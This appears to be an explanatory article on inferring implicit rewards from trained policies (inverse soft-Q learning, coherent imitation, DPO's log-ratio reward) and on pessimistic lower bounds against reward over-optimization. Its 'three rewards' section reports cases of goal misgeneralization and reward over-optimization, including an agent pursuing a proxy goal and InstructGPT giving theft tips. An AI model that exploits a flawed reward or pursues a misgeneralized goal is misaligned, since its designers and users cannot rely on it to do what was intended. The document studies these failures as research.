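# Recovering implicit rewards from trained policies and applying pessimism to them

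## Policies, rewards and pessimism

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by receiving numerical rewards. Engineers usually write down or train a reward function, then use an optimization procedure to search for behaviour that earns a high reward. A smaller family of methods starts from a system that already behaves in some way and infers a reward that would explain its behaviour. A researcher can then apply pessimism to that reward, which means choosing by a lower bound on an uncertain quantity instead of the best guess. Pessimism has a good record with rewards that people estimate from data, but its benefit is much less clear when the reward was inferred from the system whose goals are in doubt.

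### States, actions and return

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For example, a state might be a patient's vital signs and an action a choice of treatment (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). A policy π gives the probability of each action in a state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t.

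Suppose a cleaning robot's battery is either charged or flat. Cleaning while charged earns a reward of 1 and drains the battery. Cleaning while flat earns 0 and changes nothing. Recharging earns 0 and fills the battery. With γ = 0.9 and a charged start, a policy that always cleans earns 1 and then nothing, for a return of 1. A policy that alternates between cleaning and recharging earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of about 5.26.

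In the flat state, both actions earn zero immediate reward, but recharging is clearly better. The Q-function captures this difference because Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Under the alternating policy, its value with a flat battery is about 4.74 for recharging and 4.26 for cleaning.

The same terms apply to a language model in a simpler form. The prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the action, and the episode ends there, so the return is the reward r(x,y). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a single-step "bandit" problem, after the slot machines in probability textbooks. This framing treats a response of a thousand tokens as one action. It doesn't work for agents that call tools and react to the results, because their state changes after each action and the Q-function is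 needed again.

### Soft optimality

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and engineers fit an explicit reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to those comparisons. They then train the language model to score well. Pure maximization goes badly, though. A model that maximized a "safety reward" and nothing else would tend to refuse every request, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

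maximize E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over responses that π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The temperature β sets the price of divergence. The policy that maximizes this objective is the soft-optimal policy, and it has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

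Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, so π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) times exp(r(x,y)/β). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives an elementary proof that this soft-optimal policy maximizes the objective. For any candidate policy q, substituting the formula turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of q from the soft-optimal policy. The term β log Z(x) does not depend on q, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when q is the soft-optimal policy.

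Some invented numbers show what the temperature does. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Soft-optimal, β = 10 | Soft-optimal, β = 1 | Soft-optimal, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0 | 0.671 | 0.353 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.200 | 1 | 0.212 | 0.274 | 0.035 |
| C | 0.100 | 2 | 0.117 | 0.373 | 0.962 |

At β = 10 the policy barely moves from the reference, while at β = 0.25 it is close to a plain maximizer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains the formula's Bayesian interpretation, in which the reference policy is the prior and exp(r/β) replaces the likelihood. According to Dymetman, the formula dates back to control theory in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

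In sequential decisions, the Q-function replaces the reward, as in the derivation in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The soft-optimal policy π(a|s) is proportional to π_ref(a|s) times exp(Q(s,a)/β), where Q includes future rewards minus future divergence penalties. A rule based only on immediate reward would give the flat-battery robot no reason to recharge.

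Several methods for extracting a reward from a policy invert this formula, or its multi-step version, to compute the reward from the trained policy and the reference policy. Some older forms of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, use no reference policy and look for rewards under which the behaviour is simply optimal. Taking logarithms of the β = 1 column divided by the reference column recovers rewards spaced exactly one apart, but their absolute level is lost in Z(x), so behaviour alone does not determine a unique reward. An observer who wrongly believed that β was 2 would get rewards spaced two apart from the same probabilities. The inversion also assumes that training reached the optimum. The algorithms that developers actually run for RLHF optimize surrogates that only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through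 a Bayesian Lens* acknowledges, so a real model's probabilities reflect both the reward and incomplete optimization.

### Over-optimization and the lower confidence bound

The forward formula treats r as given, but r is estimated from a finite set of comparisons, and optimizing a policy against it favors responses that the estimate overrates. At first the estimated and true rewards rise together, but later the estimate keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called over-optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a setup taken from earlier work by Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model labels the data for smaller proxy models in place of human judges. Because the gold scores are available, the experimenters can see when the proxy and gold rewards diverge.

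Pessimism is the standard remedy, and it is easiest to understand through an example with two options and no language model, adapted from Rashidinejad and colleagues. Option 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Option 2 gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.25. The dataset has 100 draws of option 1 and one draw of option 2, which happened to give 1. The observed averages are therefore 0.5 and 1, and choosing the option with the higher average means choosing the worse one.

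A lower confidence bound subtracts a penalty that shrinks as draws accumulate. The penalty here is √(log(2K/δ) / (2N)), where K is the number of options, N is the number of draws of the option being scored, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.15 for option 1 and 1.48 for option 2. The scores become 0.35 and −0.48, so option 1 ranks first.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the problem persists in large datasets. For any size from 500 draws up, there are cases where choosing the option with the highest average reward has an expected loss of nearly 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the best option supplies more than nine tenths of the data. Choosing by the lower bound instead gives a loss that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the dataset's size. But if the best option makes up more than half of the data,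 copying the most frequent choice does better than pessimism in this one-state setting, with an error that falls exponentially as the dataset grows. A competent actor's choices therefore carry information beyond the recorded rewards.

Xiong and colleagues explain why the same approach works for soft-optimal policies. How far the trained policy falls short of another policy depends on how much the estimate understates the true reward on the other policy's responses, and how much it overstates the true reward on the trained policy's own responses. The overestimate is more dangerous because training steers the policy towards responses where the estimate is too high. Replacing the estimate with a lower bound prevents overestimates, which leaves a shortfall of at most twice the penalty, averaged over the other policy's responses. So the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy whose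 responses the data cover well, but the guarantee does not extend to other policies.

Pessimism needs a penalty for uncertainty, but an ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no indication of its error, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Counting how often each response was sampled does not help either, since almost no response occurs twice. The common workaround is to train an ensemble of reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Coste and colleagues trained five that differed only in random seed, then scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

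With a quarter of the preference labels deliberately flipped, both rules avoided over-optimization when the policy generated many responses and returned the top-scoring one. In this setting, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over single reward models. Under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small divergence penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably hurt performance. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and the gold scores used as ground truth came from a model.

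Hahami and colleagues show that these rules are related. Suppose an adversary can shift the reward distribution towards bad outcomes, subject to a penalty per unit of divergence that is also β. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β). For an ensemble, the effective reward approaches the minimum as the penalty goes to zero, and the plain mean as the penalty becomes very large. In the table above, with β = 1, suppose response C's reward of 2 has a variance of 4 and the other two rewards are certain. C's effective reward drops to 0, and its probability falls from 0.373 to 0.074, below its probability under the reference policy.

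The weak point is the estimate of σ², which has a relative error of about 71% with five ensemble members. Reward models that share a pretrained base can also share mistakes, in which case their scores agree and the penalty vanishes where it is needed.

### Three rewards

The error in a reward estimate depends on which reward it is compared with, and for a trained model there are three candidates. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) adopts a distinction between the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective that they build into training, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. For a language model, these become the reward that a human teacher holds, the reward that the training process used, and the reward that the trained policy pursues, which is its behavioural objective.

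The teacher's reward can differ from the training reward, which can in turn differ from the learned system's objective. Over-optimization is the first kind of gap. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls closing the first gap outer alignment and closing the second inner alignment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates an inner alignment failure with a video game agent that earned reward if and only if it collected a coin. The reward was correct, but the agent learned to run to the end of the level, which had coincided with collecting the coin throughout training.

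Shah and colleagues built a similar case in a small grid world. Apples give a reward of +1, collisions with monsters give −1, and shields give nothing but protect against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept favouring shields in 200-step tests after the monsters were gone. During training, "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" produced equally good behaviour. They conclude that several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour and that, since their definition ties goals to a setting, a system has no unique revealed objective.

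The two gaps can be hard to tell apart from outputs alone. InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed tips. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative even when the answer does harm. But they also note that the human labellers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the training reward may have favoured the answer.

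Researchers may use extraction methods to look for any of the three rewards. A researcher who infers a reward from human demonstrations wants the teacher's reward. A researcher who reconstructs an RLHF model's reward model from its outputs wants the training reward, and can check the result if the developers still have the original. An auditor who worries about what a model would do in a new situation wants the reward that the policy pursues, and can check the result only against more of the policy's behaviour.

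Pessimism was designed for the teacher's reward. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) object that both RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model directly to the comparisons, treat their reward estimates as if they were perfect. RLHF has a reward model whose estimates can be reduced by a penalty, but a policy trained end to end, as in DPO, contains no separate estimate to bound.

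Inverting the soft-optimality formula gives a reward, but the policy's own probabilities define it, so a response scores high when training made it more likely than it was under the reference policy. An error bar on this reward has to come from another source. Barla and colleagues train several policies on separate slices of the preference data and look at where they disagree. This gives information about what the human judges wanted, but for the goal of one particular finished policy, there is no obvious second measurement to compare with the recovered reward.

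## Rewards from soft Q-functions and cloned policies

When an episode ends after one action, the logarithm of a probability ratio recovers the rewards up to a constant. Recovering rewards is harder when a policy acts over many steps, because its probabilities reflect Q-values, which include future rewards. To get the reward for a single step, we have to subtract the expected value of future rewards from the Q-value.

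### The soft Bellman equation in reverse

The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted value of the next state if the policy acts soft-optimally from then on. The soft value function V(s) is the value of a state before the policy has picked an action. For a reference policy π_ref and a temperature β, they satisfy two equations:

V(s) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β)

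Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Σ_a sums over actions, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states the action can lead to. In the first equation, V is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values, close to the largest when β is low and close to their average under the reference policy when β is high. The second is the soft Bellman equation. Together they give the soft-optimal policy, π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

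Moving one term of the soft Bellman equation to the other side gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

We can compute V from Q, and if we also know where each action leads, we can compute the reward. For the cleaning robot, we assume γ = 0.9, β = 1, a uniform reference policy, and that recharging a full battery leaves it full. Solving the equations then gives V = 3.07 with a charged battery and 2.56 with a flat one.

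| State and action | True reward | Soft Q | Probability | Log of probability over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, clean | 1 | 3.30 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Charged, recharge | 0 | 2.76 | 0.37 | −0.31 |
| Flat, clean | 0 | 2.30 | 0.39 | −0.26 |
| Flat, recharge | 0 | 2.76 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Cleaning drains the battery, so its reward is 3.30 − 0.9 × 2.56, which is 1 up to rounding. The same subtraction gives 0 for the other three rows. Someone who only watches the robot can learn its action probabilities, but these determine only Q − V, the last column, so V in each state has to come from another source.

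We also cannot infer from the probabilities why an agent randomizes. Economists model a worker choosing between job offers as maximizing a payoff plus a random shock that the economist cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that for one standard distribution of shocks, this model produces exactly the choice probabilities of a soft-optimal agent with a uniform reference policy, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish the two.

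### IQ-Learn

Older inverse reinforcement learning methods guessed a reward, solved a full reinforcement learning problem to find its best policy, compared that policy with the expert's, and then adjusted the guess. Later methods such as GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) train a policy against a classifier that tries to tell it apart from the expert, and this training is often unstable. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) searches only over Q-functions, because a soft Q-function already determines both a policy and a reward.

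The input is a set of expert trajectories, which record states and actions but no rewards. The offline version uses nothing else. The online version also lets the learner act in the environment and takes half of its training samples from that experience. With a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and a constant dropped, V(s) is log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), and the objective is

maximize over Q: E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γ · E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)]

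The expression inside φ is the recovered reward, so maximizing the first term raises the reward for what the expert did. In the second term, s₀ is a starting state, and V(s₀) is the best soft return that any policy could get from there under the recovered reward. Subtracting it limits the return that other policies could get. The function φ keeps the rewards from growing without limit. A common choice is φ(x) = x − x²/4, which penalizes the square of the reward. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective has a single maximum when there are finitely many states and actions and Q can be any function of them.

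Kang shows that without the squared penalty, the two terms reduce to the average log-probability of the expert's actions. This is the objective used in behavioural cloning, which copies recorded actions by supervised learning. The penalty selects one reward, since adding a function of the state alone to Q leaves the log-probability unchanged.

After training, the policy is proportional to exp Q(s,a), and the reward for a transition is Q(s,a) − γV(s′). Computing this reward requires a sample of the next state, from the environment or a model of it. With continuous actions, the sum over actions in V is intractable, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network to approximate it.

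The paper also derives the recovered reward at the optimum, which is 2 × (1 − ρ/ρ_E) for φ(x) = x − x²/4. Here ρ and ρ_E are the discounted frequencies with which the learned policy and the expert visit a given state and take a given action. The reward is positive where the learner does something less often than the expert and negative where it does so more often. If the learner copied the expert perfectly, the reward would be zero on everything the expert does, but the underlying problem includes a bonus for randomness that prevents an exact match. The recovered reward therefore measures the remaining gap between learner and expert, and whether it also tracks the task's own reward has to be tested empirically.

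IQ-Learn imitated experts very well for its time. Given a single demonstration on simulated robots, it scored 5,077 on Half-Cheetah, against the expert's 5,098, and 5,227 on Humanoid, against the expert's 5,313 and GAIL's 233. It also beat cloning on a toy problem where the one demonstration never visits a certain state, but chance sends the learner there half the time. The cloned policy had no information about what to do in that state and scored 54 out of 100, while IQ-Learn, which could act in the environment, scored 100.

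The recovered rewards correlated with the true rewards at 0.99 on CartPole (balancing a pole) and Hopper (a one-legged robot), 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the video game Pong. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.90 for GAIL's reward and 0.72 for SQIL's. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for expert transitions and 0 for others.

These figures are a bit weaker than they look. On Hopper, at least, the comparison used totals for whole episodes. In tasks where good runs last longer, a constant reward for each step survived would also score well, and CartPole's true reward is such a constant. The Pong result is more informative because the learner played nearly as well as the expert, scoring 19 against 21, even though its reward tracked the real one only loosely.

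Garg and colleagues note that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they may not carry over to a new environment. The last column of the robot's table is an extreme case. It assigns 0.20 to recharging a flat battery, although the true reward is 0, because recharging used to lead to good states. If the charger breaks, the true reward gives the robot no reason to plug itself in, but the log ratio still gives it 0.20 per step for doing so.

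### Inverse soft-Q learning for language models

For a language model that writes one response, the state can be the text so far and the action the next token. The dynamics are then trivial, since the next state is always the same text with the token added. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this setting to rewrite IQ-Learn as an addition to ordinary fine-tuning. Their objective, averaged over the training text, is

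minimize: −log π(a|s) + λ · (V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′))²

The first term is maximum likelihood, the standard training objective for next-token prediction. The second is a temporal-difference regularizer, which compares value estimates at successive steps. Since V(s) + log π(a|s) is a rescaled Q-value, the bracketed expression is the extracted reward in units of λ. The regularizer is therefore another form of IQ-Learn's squared penalty. Setting λ to zero leaves only maximum likelihood.

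A language model outputs a score for every possible next token, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't determine the scores' overall level. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat the scores as Q-values and compute V from them, so no separate value network is necessary. The regularizer then constrains the overall level, which has to change from token to token in step with the log-probabilities.

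They tested the method on a small version of PaLM 2 and on T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The tasks were summarization, grade-school mathematics and English-to-German translation. The method performed slightly but consistently better than maximum likelihood, produced more varied outputs and overfitted less on small datasets. The offline version was only slightly slower for the smallest T5 model, at 196 milliseconds per update against 189.

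With no true reward for comparison, Wulfmeier and colleagues summed the extracted reward over each sampled output and checked whether outputs with higher totals scored better on the task's usual metric. The rank correlation was 0.64 with ROUGE-1 (a measure of word overlap) on summaries, 0.43 with the translation metrics and 0.17 with correct answers in mathematics. Rewards from a model trained by maximum likelihood alone had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the mathematics correlation is low because accuracy depends only on the final number, while the extracted reward is summed over every token.

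These correlations came from an online variant, which mixes in a 10% share of the model's own samples. Wulfmeier and colleagues found this important for consistent results across tasks. A likely reason is that expert text alone contains no bad output, so the reward does not learn from it to score such output low. They used the extracted rewards only as a diagnostic. They did not train a model on them, and they present using them in RLHF as a future possibility. The metrics are also rough proxies for quality, so the correlations show that the rewards carry some information about the task, but not that they would remain reliable if a model were optimized against them.

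### Coherent soft imitation learning

IQ-Learn fits Q directly to the expert's data and gets a policy as a by-product. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) instead clone a policy first, then work out which reward would make that clone soft-optimal. They do this because when a method learns its reward and policy together, the reward starts out random and the policy quickly loses what it gained from cloning. They saw this happen when they started IQ-Learn from a cloned policy.

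Their method, CSIL, writes q for the cloned policy, p for the reference policy (uniform over actions) and α for the temperature of the inversion. The soft-optimality formula rearranges to Q(s,a) = α log(q(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s). Substituting this into the inverted soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = α log(q(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

The last two terms are potential shaping, which is built from a function of states and doesn't change the optimal policy, so Watson and colleagues drop them. They call the remaining term, α log(q/p), the coherent reward because the cloned policy is soft-optimal for it. Computing it requires no further training, since the clone gives q and the reference policy gives p. The last column of the table shows this reward for the cleaning robot.

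If the clone is already soft-optimal for its own reward, retraining on that reward with the same temperature, reference policy and environment does not change the policy. Watson and colleagues therefore retrain at a lower temperature β. For the cleaning robot, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the probability of cleaning while charged from 63% to 89%, and of recharging while flat from 61% to 87%. This retraining sharpens preferences the policy already had. It can also add new behavior, because reinforcement learning uses the environment's dynamics and can learn to return to familiar states after a mistake.

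Watson and colleagues want the reward to follow a particular pattern:

| Situation | Intended coherent reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated state, demonstrated action | zero or more |
| Demonstrated state, any other action | negative |
| State absent from the demonstrations | zero for every action |

The first two rows follow from cloning, since a good clone gives demonstrated actions more probability than a uniform policy would, and other actions less. The third row holds only if the clone returns to the uniform policy wherever it has no data, which makes log(q/p) = 0.

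This is easy with a small table of states, because each state has its own entry and an unvisited entry keeps its starting value. But an ordinary neural network's predictions can take any value away from its training data, and Watson and colleagues show one whose predictions collapse to the extremes of the action range. Such a network would make confident predictions where it had no data, and the log ratio would turn that confidence into large rewards.

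They address this with a policy architecture called HETSTAT, short for heteroscedastic stationary. The predicted spread of actions varies with the state (heteroscedastic), but before training the policy's statistics are the same in every state (stationary). The network has a wide final layer with a periodic activation function and a probability distribution over that layer's weights. This makes it approximate a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions return to its prior far from the data.

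The approximation is imperfect, so they also adjust the reward during retraining. They raise it on demonstrations and penalize it by r − 1 + exp(−r) on the state-action pairs the learner visits. This penalty is zero at r = 0 and positive everywhere else.

In a small grid with one goal and one forbidden state, Watson and colleagues trained several methods without wind and then added random wind. In the wind, the expert scored 0.052, CSIL 0.044, and the clone and IQ-Learn 0.002 each. On standard simulated robots, CSIL roughly matched the best existing method. On tasks with a 27-dimensional robot hand, where the adversarial methods struggled, it matched or beat cloning. In some cases CSIL needed only one demonstration to solve a task that the clone could not. But when a clone with plenty of demonstrations still failed, as on an image-based assembly task, CSIL failed too. Retraining with a uniform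 reference policy diverged, so Watson and colleagues used the clone as the reference. The log ratio was not expressive enough to serve as a Q-function, so they trained a separate network for that.

### Is zero a pessimistic reward?

The third row of that pattern looks a little like pessimism, because it withholds positive reward where there is no data. Watson and colleagues instead justify it by arguing that, without data, they have no basis for preferring one action to another. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "neutral reward". That description is fair within a single unseen state, because the coherent reward equals Q − V, the advantage of an action over the state's overall value, so zero for every action means that none is better than the rest.

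A reward of 0 in unseen states still affects which states the learner prefers. Suppose there are four actions, and in a demonstrated state the clone gives the expert's action a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. With α = 1, the expert's action has a reward of 1.22 and each of the others −1.61. An unseen state is then worse than following the expert, which draws the learner back to familiar states, as Watson and colleagues intend. But if something blocks the expert's action, the reward favours moving to unseen states, even dangerous ones, over taking a wrong action in a demonstrated state, because 0 is better than −1.61.

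A lower confidence bound can only fall as uncertainty grows, whereas the coherent reward moves towards zero as the data thin out, so positive rewards fall and negative ones rise. The adjustment during retraining also pulls rewards towards zero from above and below. Watson and colleagues mention an earlier method, disagreement-regularized imitation learning, that is closer to pessimism. It trains an ensemble of cloned policies and sets the reward to +1 or −1 according to how much they disagree.

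The reward's zero point also depends on a convention. Watson and colleagues found that the original coherent reward suited goal-oriented tasks poorly, because it is usually positive and the episode ends on success. Suppose each step on the demonstrated path has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. Finishing in 50 steps gives a discounted return of about 39, but hovering on the path forever gives 100. Watson and colleagues fixed this by deriving an upper bound on the reward and subtracting it everywhere. If the bound is 1.5, the reward becomes −0.5 for each step on the path and −1.5 for each step in an unseen state, so finishing early is best.

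This is an upper bound on an extracted reward, meant to get the sign right rather than to guard against error. It lowers the rewards of well-understood and poorly understood actions by the same amount. In unseen states, the coherent reward does not rank actions, and whether that discourages exploration depends on the rewards of the alternatives, so it is neither pessimistic nor neutral in general.

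### Fine-tuning a large robot policy

Scherer and colleagues scaled the method up to improve pi-0.5, Physical Intelligence's large model for controlling robots from camera images and language instructions. Their version, CSIL++, updates the networks and training procedure. They freeze pi-0.5, clone a much smaller HETSTAT policy from the same kind of demonstrations, and send the robot the average of the two models' actions. After that, they train only the small policy.

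The reward also comes from the small clone. The experiment did not invert pi-0.5 itself, so it shows that a log-ratio reward can improve a large policy, but not that such a reward can be recovered from one. Scherer and colleagues also tried having the small policy predict a correction to pi-0.5's action. The resulting reward separated expert behaviour from the learner's less clearly, which they attribute to the small policy modelling pi-0.5's errors instead of the expert's behaviour.

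The experiments used six simulated manipulation tasks with 200 demonstrations each, five random seeds and 500,000 steps of practice. The table gives the median cumulative regret. A policy that always succeeds scores 0 and one that never succeeds scores 5, so pi-0.5's 4.30 on Threading corresponds to a success rate of 14%. ResFit is a competing method that learns a correction from the task's own success signal.

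| Task | pi-0.5 | pi-0.5 with 2,000 demonstrations | CSIL++ | ResFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | not tested | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Coffee | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Mug Cleanup | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| Threading | 4.30 | 4.90 | 1.04 | 4.90 |
| Nut Assembly | 3.90 | 2.30 | 3.60 | 4.93 |
| Hammer Cleanup | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

CSIL++ reached at least 90% success on five of the six tasks, rising from 14% to 92% on Threading. It was also the only method that never fell below pi-0.5's starting performance, an expected benefit of a reward that already agrees with the initial policy. ResFit did better on Coffee and Mug Cleanup, but its results on Threading varied widely between seeds, with quartiles at 0.50 and 4.93. CSIL++ made no significant progress on Nut Assembly, a long task where using ten times as many demonstrations helped more than any reinforcement learning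 method.

On a real robot arm that had to push a cube along a track, CSIL++ performed almost perfectly after 50,000 steps, about 28 minutes of interaction. Training pi-0.5 on 50,000 additional expert demonstration samples gave a success rate of only about 50%.

The method still inherits flaws in the demonstrations. Scherer and colleagues warn that weak clones make it less efficient and that it will reinforce suboptimal habits such as hesitation. A clone of a hesitant demonstrator gives hesitating a high probability, so the log ratio rewards it, and retraining at a lower temperature can make it more frequent.

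## The log-ratio reward in direct preference optimization

Watson and colleagues computed a log-ratio reward from a policy that had finished learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses the log ratio during training. Developers fit it to human comparisons as if it were a reward model, and this trains the policy that defines it. Because a language model's response ends the episode, there are no future rewards to subtract, and one line of algebra gives the reward from the policy.

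### From the soft-optimal policy to the DPO loss

The soft-optimal policy π(y|x) for a reward r is π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Dividing by π_ref(y|x), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute because a language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities. The second term is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train without computing Z(x).

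They assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A reward gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it, and the probability depends only on the two language models:

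P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β · log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β · log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

Training chooses the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable. If y_w is the response that the judge preferred and y_l the one the judge rejected, the loss is

minimize over π: −E[log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

This is the usual loss for an explicit reward model, with the log ratio in place of the network's score. Each pair pushes the probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, in proportion to a weight σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), where r̂ is the current log-ratio reward. At the start, the trained and reference policies are identical, so every log ratio is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. When the reward of y_w exceeds that of y_l by 4, the weight is down to 0.018.

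Without Z(x), the log ratio can be used to compare responses to the same prompt, but not responses to different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same soft-optimal policy, and that the log ratio gives the member of each equivalence class for which Z(x) equals 1. Suppose one prompt has two responses with rewards of −5 and −4, and another has two with rewards of 4 and 5. If the reference probabilities are the same, the log ratios are identical for both prompts, so we can't tell from them that the first prompt has only bad answers.

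### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trained policy gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Response | Reference | Trained | Trained ÷ reference | Log-ratio reward, β = 1 | Log-ratio reward, β = 0.5 | Log of trained probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.46 | −1.61 |
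| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.46 | −0.69 |

At β = 1 the rewards are −0.92, 0 and 0.92 up to a constant, so 9.08, 10 and 10.92 would explain the policy equally well. The gap between C and A is 1.83, which under the Bradley–Terry model means people prefer C to A 86% of the time. At β = 0.5 the same two policies give only 71%. B's reward of 0 means that training left B's probability unchanged, not necessarily that B is a mediocre answer. This happens when a response's true reward equals β log Z(x).

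### What the inversion requires

Any policy is soft-optimal for its own log ratio, so the formula always gives a value. Whether that value matches the reward used in training, or the human judges' own reward, depends on the reference policy, the temperature and how far training got.

The reference model should be the one used in the divergence penalty. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that generated the responses in the preference data. For one dialogue dataset the generating model was unknown, so they approximated it by fine-tuning another model on the preferred responses. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a cruder convention of setting the reference probability to 1 when evaluators lack the reference model. The score is then the trained policy's log-probability, as in the last column of the table. This keeps the order of the responses in the table but halves the gap between C and A.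 It changes the order of the earlier three responses, which had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the worst of them ranks second by probability alone, because the reference policy had given it a probability of 0.7.

A log ratio therefore measures improvement over the reference, and it can be higher for a response that the policy produces less often. Suppose the reference gives 0.2 to the response that people prefer and 0.8 to the other, the reward gap is 1, and β = 1. The soft-optimal probabilities are then about 0.40 and 0.60. The extracted reward is correctly higher for the preferred response, but the policy still produces the other one more often. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base their critique of DPO on cases like this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that DPO matches RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy already favours the responses that people prefer.

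That seems too strong as a claim about the algebra. The gap between the log ratios is 1 in this example whichever response the policy favours, and with unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is exactly the soft-optimal one. Their more practical point is more convincing. The loss can fall while the policy still favours the wrong response, and the gradient that would correct it shrinks as the log-ratio gap grows.

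*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the temperature β as the coefficient that turns log ratios into reward units. Doubling β doubles every reward without changing their order. The value of β does matter when subtracting a penalty in the same units, and a DPO developer at least knows which β was used in the loss.

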